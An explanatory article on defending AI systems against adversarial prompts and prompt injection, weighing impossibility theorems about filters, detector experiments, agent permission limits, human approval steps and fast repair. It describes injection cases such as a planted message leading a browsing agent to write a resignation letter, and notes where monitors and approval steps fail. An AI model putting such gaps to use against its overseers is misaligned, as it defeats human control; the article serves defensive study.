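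Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt, with n at one million. A program could then search all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Writing down the number one million takes 20 bits, so if the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the program is 10,020 bits long. Yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement.

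Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The unverifiable statement concerns the length of the programs that can output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a simple word search blocks them all. The policy would be a poor one because people can ask about bombs without using the word, but the theorem does not address how well a policy serves its purpose.

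A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter. Nobody could compile that list because, as Vassilev observes, the limits are now so large that no organisation could test every prompt. This is a strong practical argument for continued searching, and it doesn't depend on Gödel.

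### Narrower limits on what a filter can do

Two papers from November 2026 prove results closer to what NIST's announcement describes, though neither was written as a reply to it. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a filter on the output of a model that can produce any text. They prove that a filter can block every text that breaks the policy, and no others, exactly when some algorithm can decide for every text whether it breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on particular phrases, but not for a rule about what a program will do when run. Under such a rule, any filter that blocks every forbidden program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

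Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Watching the program run could reveal a violation but could never prove that none will occur. With a time limit, every program can be checked, but for some the check takes about as long as running the program for the whole limit.

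These results don't show that filters usually fail. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concludes that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not typical ones. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. But their proof doesn't give a practical way to build that filter, and an attacker will not keep to a fixed pattern of use.

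NIST's practical advice is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The best support for this advice comes from experiments, such as those in which Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve defences. If the theorem did prove that no finite set of guardrails can block every attack, that would apply to the updated set too. Vassilev accepts this, and describes the goal as a state in which finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have.

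### Detecting and rejecting suspect inputs

Amer and colleagues offer a simple way to compare the measures a defender can take after release. Let α be the share of uses in which an attacker is present, σ the chance that the attack gets through, and λ the loss when it does. Over N uses, the expected harm is

N × α × σ × λ

Halving any one of these numbers halves the harm. The defender has to weigh the reduction against the useful work that each measure prevents.

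Detection lowers σ, as adversarial training does, but its main drawback is that it rejects some legitimate inputs. This may be partly unavoidable. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a protective layer around a language model cannot remove every prompt injection if the layer's output varies continuously with the prompt and it keeps every prompt useful. The proof does not cover layers that may refuse inputs.

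In a test on images, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, left an ordinary classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier learned from attacked pictures made to fool both networks at once. In use, the system rejects a picture if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the thresholds to reject about 5% of unaltered pictures, then attacked the whole system with full knowledge of it. These are the shares of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector:

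| Pictures | New detector, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | Four older detectors, same limit | New detector, ℓ2 limit of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 98% to 100% | 96% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 57% | 97% to 99% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 99.7% to 100% | 38% |

Most of the improvement came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier. In a single CIFAR-10 comparison, removing this training raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%. Another part of the method, which makes the attacked training pictures resemble the target class inside the classifier, improved accuracy on unaltered pictures but weakened detection. The ℓ2 results are partly due to the attack limit of 3.0, which is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10. The detector may have done better on STL-10 because its pictures are larger, so the same limit allows less change per pixel.

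On CIFAR-10, the system stops about 43% of the attacks that fool the classifier. In Pan and Yao's comparison, PGD training gave the same type of network 44% robust accuracy, so the protection is similar, although the comparison slightly favours the detector because its attackers had to produce a chosen wrong label. The PGD-trained network classified 85% of unaltered pictures correctly. The classifier behind the detector gets 93% right, but the system rejects 5.5% of these pictures. A rejection is better than an error only if a person can look at the picture.

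When attacks are rare, the detector also rejects many legitimate pictures for each attack it stops. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pictures are attacks. At these rates, the detector stops 43 attacks and rejects about 5,500 legitimate pictures, or nearly 130 per attack. With a threshold that rejects 1% of legitimate pictures, it stops about 22 attacks and rejects about 1,000 legitimate pictures, or 46 per attack.

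Safeguards around language models have improved a lot in some settings. Anthropic tested its models in browser use against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. Because the old safeguards barely helped, we can infer little about σ from the presence of a detector alone.

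### Limiting what an agent may do

Limits on permissions lower λ. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward the user's tax documents, whatever instructions a planted message contains. Repeating the attack doesn't help, because each attempt has zero chance of success.

Limits on actions can also be exact, unlike judgements about text. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor that stops a program just before it takes any action on a forbidden list and otherwise lets it run. The monitor makes no errors if it sees every action and can stop each one. This protection fails when a permitted action has harmful content. An agent with permission to write a summary can still write a false one, and to catch it the monitor would have to judge the text.

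In Pérez-Acle's scheme, the list of permitted programs must include every program the gatekeeper is required to admit and exclude any it is required to refuse. Other programs may be included or left out. These requirements determine how much useful work the list blocks.

OpenAI recommends that Atlas users run the agent logged out of their accounts, or let it log in only to the sites a task needs. The agent is also designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as buying something or sending an email. In the resignation example, an attentive user would notice a letter to the chief executive instead of an out-of-office reply. But each request takes time, and a user who approves them all without reading gets no protection. Amer and colleagues warn that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight. OpenAI also suggests giving the agent narrow instructions, which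 mainly lowers σ because a planted text has less room to influence a well-defined task.

How much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on the task. A logged-out agent can compare the prices of public hotel listings just as well, but it can't book a room through the user's account. The limits interfere most with answering email, which requires the agent to read text from strangers and act on it.

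### Fast repair

Fast repair lowers N, the number of times attackers can use a weakness before the developer fixes it. Suppose attackers send a working injection to 1,000 agents a day and it succeeds 2% of the time. That makes 20 victims a day, or 600 if the repair takes 30 days and 60 if it takes three. Those days are counted from the first attack, not the first report, so slow detection can cancel the benefit of a quick fix. Vassilev notes that an attack found in one company's system usually turns up soon in others with the same weakness, so a prompt warning to other companies can reduce their N too.

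Repair can also lower α by making attacks unprofitable. If an attack costs $50,000 to find and earns $5,000 a day, the attacker breaks even after ten days. If the developer reliably fixes such weaknesses within a week, the attacker loses money, even though every new version still has weaknesses. This reasoning does not apply to attackers who want something other than money, or who can find attacks cheaply with their own model.

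The quickest repair is often a crude rule, such as blocking all calendar invitations that contain links. This also blocks legitimate invitations until the developer replaces the rule with a more precise fix. Retraining takes longer, and the developer has to check that the new model still resists old attacks and still does its job.

Fixing a weakness doesn't help people who were attacked before the fix. A user can change a stolen password but can't make a leaked medical record private again, so limiting the agent's access to such records matters more than fixing the weakness quickly.
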